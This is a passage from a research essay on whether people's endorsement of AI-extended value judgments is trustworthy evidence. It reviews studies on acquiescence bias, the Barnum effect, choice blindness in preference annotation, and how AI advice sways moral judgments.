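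This comes close to measuring blind agreement, because the participants gave their ratings before the model made any prediction. However, all the statements were about abortion, and the model had plenty of information about each person's views on it. Predicting the same person's views on another topic, such as assisted dying, would be a harder test.

### OpenAI's return to its participants

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) asked about 1,000 people in 19 countries to each rank four possible answers to between 5 and 20 prompts. A model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Politeness towards OpenAI's rules can't explain this agreement, because participants were ranking answers, not reviewing the Spec. But the Spec was OpenAI's own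 document, not an extension of the participants' judgments.

OpenAI then extended the participants' judgments by using the disagreements to propose changes to the Spec. In one version, a model drafted changes and kept those that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In another, a researcher drafted the changes and a model checked whether the participants' written explanations supported them. OpenAI adopted some of the proposals but says it did not validate the final ones with participants. It adds that doing so would require asking people about each proposed change and its effects on the model's behaviour, which is roughly the endorsement test.

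*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) brought back 685 of its original participants for the follow-up, which tested the scores based on participants' written criteria. A model rewrote the most popular answer to each of 140 original prompts twice, once using the criteria and once simply to make it clearer and more helpful. The returning participants ranked the old answer and the two new ones for prompts they had rated before. Another 297 people who were new to the project also ranked the answers.

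When two answers had different scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores predicted the crowd's combined ranking better, matching about three-quarters of its pairwise orderings.

Results were similar for returning and new participants. This suggests that the scores reflect tastes many people share more than those specific to the original judges, which may be because the scores combine criteria from many people.

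Returning participants were given new answers to prompts they had already thought about and had the chance to write criteria for. This would be like asking Ruth to compare new replies to the woman with the blood-pressure tablets. The harder question is whether her judgment about that woman has any bearing on the case of the man with back pain, and none of these projects asked its original judges a question of that kind.

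| Project | What people saw | Who they were | Question | Result | Test of fidelity on new cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Collective Constitutional AI*, vote | Separate principles | 1,002 original participants | Agree, disagree or pass? | Cut-off of 0.723 for group-aware consensus | No, these are source judgments |
| *Collective Constitutional AI*, model | Answers from two models | Surge AI workers | Which reply is better? | Equal on helpfulness, public model slightly behind on harmlessness | No, wrong judges |
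| Bell and colleagues | Two constitutions | 51 new recruits | Which do you prefer? | 41 to 10 for the grounded one | No, wrong judges |
| Bakker and colleagues | Group statements and others' opinions | People who wrote the opinions | How far do you agree? | Best statement beat best opinion 65% of the time | No, same question |
| Tessler and colleagues | Statements by machine and human | People who wrote the opinions | Which do you prefer? | 56% for the machine | No, same question |
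| Fish and colleagues, final statements | Statements on abortion | 100 new recruits | How well does it capture your view? | 84 "excellently" or better | No, wrong judges |
| Fish and colleagues, hidden ratings | Example statements | 100 original participants | How well does it capture your view? | Model ordered 86.7% of pairs correctly | Partly: new statement, same topic |
| OpenAI | Four answers per prompt | About 1,000 participants | Rank them | About 80% agreement with the Spec | No, the Spec came from OpenAI |
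| Hitzig and colleagues | New answers to earlier prompts | 685 original participants and 297 new ones | Rank them | Higher score won just over 60% of the time | Partly: new answers, same prompts |

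## How much agreement comes from a habit of saying yes or from vague wording?

Even if a project asked its original judges whether they endorsed verdicts on new cases, some of their yeses would be poor evidence that the verdicts were faithful. A judge may say yes out of a habit of agreeing with almost any statement, which survey researchers call acquiescence, or because the verdict is so vague that almost everyone would sincerely agree with it.

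### Why do people say yes?

More than a hundred studies have found acquiescence, according to Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options*. They describe three explanations, each with some evidence. Some people are polite by temperament and agree to avoid friction. Others assume that the researchers believe the statement and defer to them, especially if they see the researchers as higher in status. People who want to finish quickly tend to look for reasons why a statement is true and stop once they find one.

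Suppose Ruth is in a hurry when she reads that the chatbot should refer the man with back pain to a clinician. She remembers that blood thinners can be dangerous and ticks "yes". If the screen had proposed answering him instead, she might have thought of the late hour and ticked "yes" to that.

An endorsement test could make this worse. Ruth knows that the verdict is supposed to follow from her own answers, so rejecting it may feel like telling the researchers that their model failed. She also hasn't considered the case before, so she may have no settled opinion to check the verdict against.

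### What happens when researchers reverse the statement?

Hill and Roberts tested 53 questions about rumours, conspiracies and political facts on thousands of people in the United States and China (*Acquiescence Bias Inflates Estimates of Conspiratorial Beliefs and Political Misperceptions*, 2023, corrected in 2025). Each respondent randomly saw either a statement or its opposite. If nobody agreed out of habit, the share who agreed with "Pope Francis endorsed Donald Trump" would match the share who disagreed with "Pope Francis did not endorse Donald Trump".

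On all but one question, more people seemed to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing, though the size of the difference varied widely. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director told Congress about new emails on Hillary Clinton's server shortly before the 2016 election, but only 22% disagreed with the opposite claim. On whether the Chinese government created the coronavirus as a weapon, the wording made little difference among American respondents. Hill and Roberts conclude that acquiescence inflates estimates of such beliefs by up to 50%.

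Most of these questions were about facts, but a few were closer to value judgments. For example, 80% agreed that presidential candidates should accept the outcome of an election they narrowly lose, but when the statement said that candidates need not accept it, only 52% disagreed. The two statements aren't perfect opposites, since someone might think accepting defeat is admirable but optional. However, the pattern also held for 35 questions that the researchers could reverse just by adding or removing "not".

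The differences tended to be larger in China, perhaps because many of the rumours were American and respondents had never heard of them. This is a bad sign for endorsement tests, which deliberately ask judges about cases they have not considered.

Hill and Roberts originally reported that less educated people acquiesced more. Adam Bouyamourn, Andrés Cruz and Joseph Ornstein then alerted them to an error in the data. The survey company had entered −3105 for 14 respondents with no recorded education level, and the analysis treated that number as a real value. In their 2025 correction, Hill and Roberts report that fixing the error reversed the result, so that more educated people seemed to acquiesce more, contrary to decades of research.

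The researchers who had found the error repeated the experiment in August 2025 on two survey platforms. On the original platform, people who said they had postgraduate degrees again seemed to acquiesce most. On a higher-quality panel, where the researchers could check people's education against the company's records, education made no difference to acquiescence. The best explanation is that some people on the the original platform lied about their degrees and answered carelessly, and that attention checks did not catch them all.

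Acquiescence still appeared, but it was much weaker on the better panel. The average difference between the two wordings was about 15 percentage points in the original survey and 12 in the repeat on the same platform, but only 5 on the better panel. Part of a high endorsement rate may therefore reflect how researchers recruited their judges. Giving people a "not sure" option doesn't seem to solve the problem, because on the better panel the wording mattered most when that option was available.

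### Would different answer options help?

Researchers could avoid yes-or-no questions. They could ask Ruth whether the chatbot should answer the man or refer him, rather than whether she agrees that it should refer him. Survey researchers call these item-specific options because each one is an answer to the particular question rather than a degree of agreement.

Saris and colleagues compared agree/disagree questions with item-specific ones in experiments within the European Social Survey and found that the item-specific questions produced much better data. They argue that agree/disagree questions take extra work to answer because people have to form an opinion and then translate it into a level of agreement. Disagreement is also hard to interpret. Someone who disagrees with "I am generally a happy person" could be miserable, or could be happy all the time and think "generally" is too weak.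 A review by Dykema, Schaeffer and colleagues, *Towards a Reconsideration of the Use of Agree-Disagree Questions*, also recommends item-specific options.

Other studies have found little benefit from item-specific questions. Lelkes and Weiss's *Much ado about acquiescence* (2015) compared the two formats using questions from the 2012 American National Election Study about political efficacy, people's sense that they can understand and influence politics. The formats were equally reliable and valid, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. Lelkes and Weiss conclude that either agree/disagree questions do not harm the data or item-specific questions do not fully eliminate acquiescence.

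*Investigating acquiescence response bias in a few Swedish questions* (Wessman, 2023) randomly assigned 4,444 people in Sweden to one of three question formats. Two of the groups also rated a pair of contradictory proposals, such as shrinking the public sector and expanding it. Fewer than 1% gave both proposals in a pair the most favourable answer. Contrary to Wessman's expectation, average agreement was highest with item-specific options, but these answers also correlated slightly better with related characteristics such as political ideology.

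Wessman concludes that acquiescence may be less of a problem in Sweden. That could be right, but the check for contradictions was lenient. The agree/disagree scale had four levels of agreement and only one of disagreement, and someone who partially agreed with both proposals did not count as contradicting themselves. Each person also saw both versions, so they could notice a contradiction and avoid it. The item-specific questions appeared one per screen while the others appeared in a grid, so Wessman could not isolate the effect of the answer options.

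*Acquiescence Bias and Criterion Validity* (2026) helps explain why results differ so much. Across 160 tests, it finds that acquiescence can badly distort the relationship between two attitudes, even making a positive relationship look negative or the reverse. The size of the bias varies with the sample and the attitudes measured. Balancing positive and negative statements may help, but the estimated relationships still depend on how researchers build the scale and model the answers.

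A habit of saying yes can also distort the analysis of an endorsement test. Suppose researchers find that judges who trust AI endorse more verdicts. If they measured trust by asking judges whether they agreed with statements like "AI is reliable", a few judges who tend to say yes to everything could produce the correlation, even if trust had no influence on endorsement.

Because acquiescence varies so much, researchers need to measure it in their own test rather than borrow an estimate from another survey. Item-specific options may be worth using, but they don't remove the need for that measurement. If the screen shows Ruth the model's verdict and then asks "answer or refer?", she can still defer to the model by picking the option it chose.

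### A correction for bare yes/no verdicts

One way to measure acquiescence is to divide the judges at random into two groups. One group sees the extended verdict, "The chatbot should refer him," and the other sees the counter-verdict, "The chatbot should answer him." The judges answer yes or no without seeing any reasons, since good arguments for each verdict could persuade both groups, which would look like acquiescence.

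Suppose that a share *a* of judges say yes to whatever they see, and that a share *p* of the rest truly agree with the extended verdict. Everyone else in that remaining group agrees with the counter-verdict. The endorsement rate E for the extended verdict then includes all the yes-sayers plus the people who truly agree with it:

E = a + (1 − a)p

The endorsement rate for the counter-verdict, E′, includes the same share of yes-sayers plus the people who truly disagree with the extended verdict:

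E′ = a + (1 − a)(1 − p)

Adding the two equations makes *p* disappear, because everyone who isn't a yes-sayer accepts exactly one of the verdicts:

E + E′ = 2a + (1 − a) = 1 + a

So the share of yes-sayers is:

a = E + E′ − 1

And the share of the rest who truly agree is:

p = (E − a) ÷ (1 − a)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 89% of the first group endorse the extended verdict and 31% of the second endorse the counter-verdict. Then a = 0.89 + 0.31 − 1 = 0.20, and p = 0.69 ÷ 0.80, or about 0.86. One judge in five would have said yes to either verdict, yet the corrected figure is only about 3 points below the original 89%.

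The correction is small here because most judges agreed with the verdict. The difference between *E* and *p* is *a*(1 − *p*), so yes-sayers inflate the result most when few other people agree. With the same 20% of yes-sayers, a verdict that only 10% of the others accept would have an endorsement rate of 28%. Acquiescence therefore raises the endorsement rate of bad extensions more than that of good ones, which makes them harder to tell apart.

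The formula also doesn't show what the yes-sayers believe. In the first example, 69% of all judges truly agree and would reject the counter-verdict. The 20% who say yes to everything might all privately agree with the extended verdict, or none of them might, so true agreement overall could be anywhere from 69% to 89%. Hill and Roberts suggest a different correction, which averages the share who accept a statement with the share who reject its opposite. Here that gives 79%, the same as assuming that half the yes-sayers truly agree.

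Both corrections assume that yes-saying is equally common in the two groups. Hill and Roberts note that this is untested and advise researchers to also report the results for each wording separately. The assumption could easily fail in an endorsement test. For example, if "refer him" sounds like the cautious choice, people who haven't thought about the case may accept it more readily than "answer him".

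The formula also assumes that everyone who isn't a yes-sayer accepts one verdict and rejects the other. Real judges will sometimes do something else:

| What some judges do | Effect on the estimate of *a* |
|---|---|
| Say no to everything | Falls by their share |
| Reject both verdicts for good reasons | Falls by their share |
| Think either verdict would be acceptable | Rises by their share |
| Answer at random | No change, but *p* moves towards 0.5 |

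Ruth might reject both verdicts, because she wanted the chatbot to warn the man about bleeding at once and then send him to a clinician. If enough judges felt the same way, *a* could be negative. The survey by Hill and Roberts had one exception to the usual pattern. On the question of whether the US government planned the 9/11 attacks, the original wording produced an estimate 12.5 points lower than the reversed wording.

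A judge who finds both verdicts acceptable is harder to deal with, because she may sincerely think the case is a close call, yet she gives the same answers as a yes-sayer. The formula measures how many people would accept either verdict, but only further questions can establish why.

Chance also affects the estimate. With 100 judges in each group, the 0.20 in the example would have a margin of error of about 0.11. Researchers can narrow this by using more judges or combining results from many cases, but an average over many cases could hide that nearly all the yes-saying occurs on a few difficult ones.

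None of the moral graph or collective constitution projects reported showing judges an opposite verdict in this way, so there is no E′ for correcting their results.

### Descriptions that fit everyone

People can also honestly consider a statement and accept it only because it would be true of almost anyone. Psychologists call this the Barnum effect or the Forer effect.

In *The Fallacy of Personal Validation*, Forer (1949) gave 39 psychology students a questionnaire about their interests and ambitions. A week later, each student received a typed personality sketch with their name on it. The students didn't know that the sketches were all identical and that Forer had taken most of the text from an astrology book. The sketches included statements such as "You have a tendency to be critical of yourself."

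*The Barnum Effect in Personality Assessment* (Dickson and Kelly, 1985) reports that the 39 students rated how well the sketch revealed their basic characteristics at an average of 4.3 on a scale from 0 to 5, with 34 of them giving it a 4 or a 5. They also marked each of the 13 statements as true, false or uncertain, and accepted 10.2 on average.

Only two of the 39 students accepted all 13 statements, and only 12 accepted that some of their aspirations were unrealistic, so they weren't just saying yes to everything. But 38 agreed that they tended to be critical of themselves. If Forer had given another class the opposite statement, that they were never critical of themselves, most would probably have rejected it. The correction for acquiescence would then have shown almost no yes-sayers and nearly complete true agreement. That agreement would be real, but it wouldn't be evidence that the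 questionnaire had revealed anything about a particular student.

Forer called a client's confirmation useless when the statement applies to everyone. He also found that overall ratings were more misleading than answers about individual statements. One student accepted only 5 of the 13 statements and rated the sketch 2, but rated the questionnaire behind it 4. Similarly, Ruth might reject several extended verdicts and still say that the model understands her. An endorsement test should therefore ask her about each verdict separately.

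Similar results have appeared with descriptions attributed to computers. In *The influence of algorithms on political and dating decisions*, participants answered personality questions and then all received the same vague report, supposedly from an algorithm. On average, they rated its accuracy at 6.71 on a scale from 1 to 9. The researchers used the report so that participants would take the algorithm's later recommendations seriously. A chatbot that opens with a pleasant but generic summary of Ruth's values might likewise lead her to take its verdicts more seriously.

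In *Super-intelligence or Superstition?*, Lee, Amores and colleagues (2024) told 238 people that they would receive personal predictions about how they would invest. Participants played an investment game and filled in questionnaires, then read predictions supposedly based on AI, astrology and a personality test. Lee and colleagues had written the predictions in advance, with variations by ChatGPT. Half the participants read that they were rational investors who could expect above-average returns, and the other half read that they were impulsive and would do worse.

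For the AI prediction, the flattering version scored about 5.1 out of 7 for validity in the study's reference group, women with a bachelor's degree. The unflattering version scored 1.19 points lower. People rated the predictions as slightly more personal than valid, although neither version used anything they had said or done. These results suggest that flattery raises ratings, but no group received genuine predictions, so the study can't show how much better an accurate one would have scored. Values cards may also benefit from flattery, since a card like "Igniting Curiosity" describes its owner in terms that most people would be happy to accept.

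### Why a vague verdict earns endorsement

The model might avoid choosing between "answer" and "refer" by concluding that the chatbot should put the man's safety first while respecting his right to information. Ruth would almost certainly endorse that, and so would Tom and Ines, who disagree with her about when to refer people. A chatbot could follow this verdict and either answer the man or send him to a clinician, so Ruth's endorsement would not show that the model had worked out what she wanted.

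How strongly a judge's yes shows that a description is hers depends on how often she would also say yes to one that wasn't. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Ruth would accept a vague values card 95% of the time if it came from her own interview and 90% of the time if it came from someone else's. If the card was equally likely to have come from either interview, her yes would raise the chance that it was hers from 50% to 51%. Now suppose she would accept a more specific card 90% of the time if it was hers and 30% if it wasn't. Her yes would then raise the chance to 75%, so the specific card provides much better evidence even though its endorsement rate is lower.

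This is why the near-identical selection rates for cards from the same and different questions in the moral graph trial were hard to interpret. Collective constitutions may have a related problem, because choosing the statements with the widest support can favour vague ones. Almost everyone can agree that an AI should be respectful, but some of those people will probably disagree with a principle that specifies when it should refuse a request.

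Yun and colleagues saw this happen with answers that a model wrote on people's behalf. Answers from their depersonalised baseline, which used randomly chosen values, still averaged between 3.35 and 3.70 out of 6 for being "like me". Some participants said they gave these answers middling scores because the answers were nice or general enough to fit any set of values. One participant gave top marks both to the answer based on his own chats and to the one from a persona designed to be his opposite. He said the two didn't contradict each other because they brought out different things he believed.

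The chat-based answers beat the opposite persona by more when the questions were more specific. The margin was just under 2 points on two broad questions, about wealth and about community versus individual freedom, and about 2.6 points on questions that participants had written themselves. Details from the conversations, such as one participant's fear of heights, made answers feel personal, so a judge might endorse an answer because it mentions something familiar about her, even if she disagrees with its conclusion.

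Researchers can partly avoid this problem by asking people to pick out their own description instead of rating it. In an experiment published in 2008, psychologists gave 52 college students real and bogus versions of their personality profile and of a summary of their astrological chart. The accuracy ratings showed a Barnum effect for both kinds of description. But the students picked out their real personality profile more often than chance, which they couldn't do with their astrological summary.

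## Do people notice when a judgment attributed to them is not theirs?

Judges may accept a verdict because the test presents it as their own, since people expect to agree with themselves. A model might misread Ruth's three answers and tell her that its verdict follows from them. Her yes is informative only if she would notice such a mistake.

Psychologists have studied a more extreme case by secretly reversing answers that people gave a few minutes earlier. Many people don't object, and some defend the opposite of what they said.

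### Swapping a choice

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, named this effect choice blindness. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces:

1. The experimenter held up two photographs, and the participant pointed to the face they found more attractive.
2. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid one across the table. In three of the 15 trials, a hidden second card let the experimenter hand over the face the participant had rejected.
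3. The participant picked up the photograph. In the swapped trials and three ordinary ones, the experimenter asked why they had chosen it.

Participants objected straight away to only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%. Even counting the swaps they claimed to have noticed when questioned later, they detected at most 26%. They did no better when the two faces looked very different.

Some participants praised features that only the wrong face had. Others seemed to be describing the woman they had originally picked, for example by saying they had chosen a solemn-looking woman because she smiled. Raters found the explanations for swapped faces just as confident, detailed and emotional as the explanations for unswapped faces. So if Ruth fluently explains why a verdict fits her, her explanation is weak evidence that it does. Asking her whether she would spot a mistake wouldn't help either, because 84% of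 the participants who noticed nothing believed they would have noticed a swap.

People also miss changes to their recorded moral opinions, which they may care about more than which of two strangers they find more attractive. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements on a nine-point scale. About half rated general moral principles and the rest rated current controversies. A lightly glued slip then came off the page, revealing reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that large-scale government surveillance of email should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The experimenter then asked participants to read three of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

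Participants noticed 34% of the reversed principles and 49% of the reversed statements about current issues as they read them. Overall, 69% accepted at least one reversal, and 53% argued unequivocally against their original view at least once. People with more extreme ratings were more likely to notice, but participants still missed 31% of the reversals of ratings at either end of the scale.

Those who did notice usually blamed themselves, saying they must have misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale. If a verdict surprised Ruth, she might likewise conclude that her earlier answers had been careless, when in fact the model had misinterpreted them.

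### Swapping annotators' preferences between AI answers

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted the experiment to the kind of choice developers often use to train chatbots, in which annotators pick the better of two replies. Wu recruited 50 people on Prolific and had each choose the better reply in 20 pairs. After four of these choices, Wu showed them the reply they had rejected on the next page, labeled as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify the choice.

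Annotators objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps, so 91% went undetected. Of the 50 annotators, 39 missed all four of theirs. Language models then sorted the written justifications by which reply they drew on, and Wu reports a manual check of the results:

| Justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the displayed reply is not the one selected | 18 | 9% |
| Draws on the reply the annotator originally chose | 69 | 34.5% |
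| Draws on the swapped reply | 42 | 21% |
| Too generic to trace to either reply | 71 | 35.5% |

In one of the 42 cases that drew on the swapped reply, the question was why Lucifer is called the morning star. The annotator had chosen a reply about the planet Venus. When the page showed the other reply, which wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet, the annotator praised it as specific and accurate.

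However, annotators clearly adopted the swapped reply only about a fifth of the time. More often, their reasons matched their original choice, so they had kept some of their original preference even though they didn't object to the swap. Generic justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", could have come from people who weren't paying attention to either reply.

There are also reasons to think a careful endorsement test would catch more errors. The annotators' choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, barely above chance, so many of them may not have had a strong preference to defend. They also saw only one reply, without the alternative. Wu never asked whether it was the one they had chosen, so they had to volunteer any objection in a box meant for something else. In an endorsement test, Ruth answers a direct question, and "no" is an ordinary answer.

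### Did they notice and say nothing?

Nine of Wu's annotators didn't object to any of their swaps but described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Another 11 had objected at least once, so 40% of the annotators showed some awareness of it.

In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) argue that much of the effect comes from people detecting a swap but hesitating to say so. They had 64 people choose between pairs of pictures, swapped eight of each person's choices and measured their pupils, which widen when people are surprised. Participants' pupils widened after swaps whether or not they reported them. Participants might stay silent because they assume they pressed the wrong key, or because they feel awkward telling an experimenter that something has gone wrong.

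Wider pupils are good evidence that people react to swaps they don't report, but they don't show that someone knows what is wrong. In the first experiment, only 11 participants had usable pupil data for swaps they reported neither at the time nor afterwards. Hall and colleagues also thought it unlikely that their participants were hiding anything, because people seemed genuinely surprised when they learned about the trick. Probably some people notice and keep quiet while others don't notice at all.

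Wu thinks that for training chatbots, it doesn't matter whether annotators miss a wrong label or notice it and stay silent, since the label is wrong either way. It matters for an endorsement test because the two problems have different remedies. If Ruth notices that a verdict isn't hers but doesn't like to say so, researchers can make it easier for her to object. If she doesn't notice, they need an independent record of what she thinks.

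### False conclusions about a person's views

Experiments that give people a false conclusion about their own views are closer to an endorsement test than experiments that swap a single answer. For *Depolarizing American voters* (2020), Strandberg, Olson and colleagues asked people in New York, during the week of the first presidential debate of 2016, to rate whether Hillary Clinton or Donald Trump better fitted each of 12 traits, such as "experienced". For 69 of them, the experimenter secretly pasted an altered copy over the survey, with many of the answers moved towards the middle.

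Participants corrected only 12% of the altered answers they discussed. The experimenter then added up the ratings with them, told them that most of their answers were "open-minded" and asked why that might be. 94% justified this description, although only a quarter of the group had originally given mostly middling answers. In the control group, where the summary was accurate, 90% did so. A researcher could not have told from these percentages alone which group had received the false summary.

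The online version is a better guide to endorsement tests, which people usually take on a screen. Online participants corrected 41% of the altered answers, and a little over 70% of both Clinton and Trump supporters justified the resulting description. Strandberg and colleagues suggest that people readily suspect a software error but don't expect answers on paper to change. They also acknowledge that "open-minded" is a compliment and that people might have resisted being called "wishy-washy". Accepting the description didn't change participants' overall ratings of the two candidates, so many of them probably agreed with it without revising their views.

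In *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Chan, Doyle and colleagues (2020) tested whether a false description of someone's values affects their later judgments. Participants repeatedly decided which of two patients should receive a donated kidney. One patient would live longer after the transplant, and the other had more children to support. Participants read that an AI model had worked out which of these two factors they cared about, but the researchers had chosen the factor at random.

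In the first experiment, 91 people made ten choices, read the assessment and then faced the same ten choices again. Their decisions hardly changed. In the second, 322 people answered questions about other considerations, such as race, and most then read an assessment before making any kidney choices. This is more like Ruth's situation, because the assessment was about a matter they hadn't yet judged. A third experiment, with 369 people, compared the AI with "expert psychologists". The table shows how often each group chose the patient who would live longer:

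| Assessment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45% | 40% |
| AI: you care more about life expectancy | 56% | 45% |
| AI: you care more about dependents | 40% | 42% |
| Psychologists: you care more about life expectancy | Not tested | 60% |
| Psychologists: you care more about dependents | Not tested | 42% |

The AI's assessment had at most a modest influence. The effect of its life-expectancy assessment narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance in the second experiment and was smaller in the third. Only the psychologists' life-expectancy assessment had a clear effect, and neither source had a detectable effect when the assessment favoured dependents. People's trust in AI may have changed since 2020, so the gap between the two sources could be different today.

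Some participants in the second experiment also had to say whether they agreed with the assessment before they made their choices. Of the 67 who read that they cared more about dependents, 46 agreed. The random assessment would have been right about many of them, so agreeing wasn't necessarily gullible. Those who agreed chose the longer-lived patient 34% of the time, and those who disagreed did so 81% of the time. Participants who read that they cared more about life expectancy also tended to choose in line with their answers. Those who agreed chose the longer-lived patient 69% of the time, and those who disagreed did so 19% of the time.

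This suggests that people can often recognise a false account of their values if asked directly. Chan and colleagues urge caution about the comparison, which was exploratory. Participants might also have made choices that fitted the answer they had just given.

The first experiment somewhat supports collecting Ruth's blind judgment first. Chan and colleagues suggest that participants resisted the assessment because they had already settled on a rule while making their own choices. But the later experiments also changed the patients and the wording, so the order may not explain the difference.

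### Do the effects last?

Researchers could ask people again later if a false attribution affected them for only a few minutes. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, tested whether the effect lasts longer, with 372 people in two experiments. Participants rated policy proposals on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers to the opposite side of the scale. They went over these answers with an experimenter and could change any that looked wrong, but they left about half of the altered answers as they were.

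A few minutes later, participants rated the same proposals on paper. When they had accepted an altered answer, their new rating was on the opposite side from their original one 73% of the time in the first experiment and 67% in the second. After a week, the figures were still 41% and 47%, compared with 12% and 17% for proposals whose answers the researchers had not altered.

People tended to accept changes to answers they were less sure of, so that comparison probably exaggerates the effect. A fairer comparison includes every altered answer, even those participants corrected, because the researchers chose at random which answers to alter. Compared with unaltered answers, the altered ones shifted by about 12 or 13 points on a 100-point scale within minutes, and about 5 to 7 points after a week.

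The effect was stronger when participants had to explain the altered answer than when they only read it back, though explaining it didn't make them significantly better at spotting the change. Researchers should therefore record whether Ruth endorses a verdict before they ask her to explain why it fits her, because her own explanation might help convince her.

The effect doesn't always last. Strandberg and colleagues note that *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) found that swaps changed people's preferences between faces at first but not a week later. Still, if Ruth endorses a verdict and does so again a week later, that doesn't prove the verdict was hers before the test, because the test itself may have led her to adopt it.

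### What changes when the case is new?

In the swapping experiments, people could check the false answer against the real one they had just given. Ruth has never judged the ibuprofen question, so she can only compare the verdict with what she thinks now, and she may still be working that out as she reads.

This probably makes a false attribution harder for Ruth to catch. As the title of *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* indicates, forgetting can't fully explain choice blindness, so people who remember their judgment may still not object. But the memory gives them a chance to object, which Ruth doesn't have.

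On the other hand, Ruth has less reason to believe what she is told. In the park, people saw their own pen marks next to the reversed statement, so to reject it they had to suppose that they had made a mistake. An extended verdict is openly a model's inference, so she can reject it by supposing only that the model was wrong.

Judges will probably miss more false attributions about new cases than about their own past answers, but be less committed to the ones they accept. Wu's 91% is not an estimate of how many wrong verdicts they would accept. To estimate that, researchers would have to tell some judges that a verdict came from their own judgments when it came from a stranger's, and measure how often they endorsed it. No published experiment appears to have done this.

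The swapping experiments apply more directly to the reasons given with a verdict, because those reasons often restate what the judge said before. Suppose Ruth reads that the model would refer the man with back pain because she referred the man who asked what "benign" meant, when she actually wanted the chatbot to answer that second man. She could easily miss this false claim about her past choice and accept the verdict based on it. Researchers can reduce the risk by showing her original answers beside the model's reasons.

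Asking Ruth for a blind judgment gives her an answer to remember in the new case too. It also gives researchers a record, so they don't have to rely on her memory. If she first says that the chatbot should answer the man, then sees "refer him" and insists that she would have said so herself, they can check her earlier answer.

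## Do the verdict and its reasons persuade the judges being asked?

Ruth may first say that the chatbot should answer the man with back pain, then read the model's verdict, "refer him", and sincerely change her mind. She knows the verdict differs from what she said and now prefers it, so she hasn't mistaken it for her own.

The verdict alone could persuade her if she takes it as advice. So could the reasons below it, such as the point that the chatbot can't know what else the man is taking. Researchers can separate the two effects by showing some people only the verdict and others the same verdict with reasons. If people are persuaded only when they see the reasons, an endorsement test could avoid the problem by showing the verdict alone.

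### The same advice with and without reasons

One experiment suggests that leaving out the reasons would not be enough. In May 2023, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl asked people about the footbridge dilemma (*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, 2025). A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a stranger off a bridge into its path, killing the stranger. Before judging whether pushing him was right, each participant read one of eight versions of a piece of advice. The advice recommended pushing or not pushing, came with or without an argument, and was attributed to either ChatGPT or an unidentified "moral advisor".

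ChatGPT wrote all of the advice in December 2022. For the versions without reasons, the researchers deleted the argument and left the recommendation unchanged. They analysed the answers of the 1,269 participants who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

| Named source | With reasons? | Approved of pushing when advised to push | Approved of pushing when advised not to | Difference |
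|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% | 57 points |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% | 59 points |
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% | 43 points |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% | 54 points |

The direction of the advice had a large effect on people's judgments, but adding reasons made no detectable difference. With about 160 people in each group, the experiment could have missed an effect of several points from the reasons, but the recommendation alone clearly accounted for most of the influence. The results for advice with reasons also closely match those of *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment* (2023), an earlier experiment by the same researchers.

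This complicates the correction for acquiescence, which compares the endorsement rates of a verdict and its counter-verdict. Even when the moral advisor gave no reasons, 78% of participants accepted the advice to push and 81% accepted the advice not to. The formula would put the share of people who say yes to everything at 0.78 + 0.81 − 1, or 59%. But these participants were judging what was right, not whether they agreed with the advisor, so a habit of agreeing is an unlikely explanation. Many of them probably used the advice to make up their minds, and the formula counts such people together with those who say yes to everything.

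Krügel and colleagues had no group without advice, so they can't say how much each recommendation changed people's judgments. They cite earlier surveys in which most people opposed pushing the stranger, which suggests that the advice to push had the larger effect. They also tested only one dilemma, a famously hard one, and think people followed the advice because it offered an easy way out, whereas Ruth may find it less difficult to decide about ibuprofen.

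Participants' plausibility ratings were a poor guide to how much the advice influenced them. They found ChatGPT's advice more plausible with an argument than without one (3.95 versus 3.29 on a scale from 0 to 6), but were no more likely to follow it. Among those who followed advice with reasons, people who thought it came from ChatGPT rated it more plausible than people who thought the same text came from a moral advisor. Krügel and colleagues suspect that participants followed the advice first and justified it to themselves afterwards. Participants may also have expected little from a chatbot and been pleasantly surprised. In either case, if Ruth endorses a verdict and calls the reasons plausible, that doesn't show the reasons changed her mind.

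### When do reasons add to the effect of a verdict?

Reasons mattered much more in an experiment by Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*. They randomly assigned 165 people in Russia to four groups, all of which judged 18 moral dilemmas:

- A control group answered without any outside influence.
- Another group first heard a robotic voice, supposedly an AI system, give its own answers.
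- A third group heard these answers with a sentence or two of ethical justification.
- Members of the last group each joined a video call with six actors who all gave the same answer.

In 12 of the dilemmas, the researchers chose answers that went against what most people would consider right. Participants who heard the supposed AI give reasons for its answers conformed more than those who heard only the answers. The difference was 0.80 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call a large effect. When it gave reasons, the AI influenced people about as much as the human majority did.

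In the video calls, 56% of the answers participants gave aloud differed from the ones they wrote privately, compared with less than 3% in each AI group. So people who agreed with the AI in public also agreed with it in private, and letting Ruth answer privately wouldn't remove its influence.

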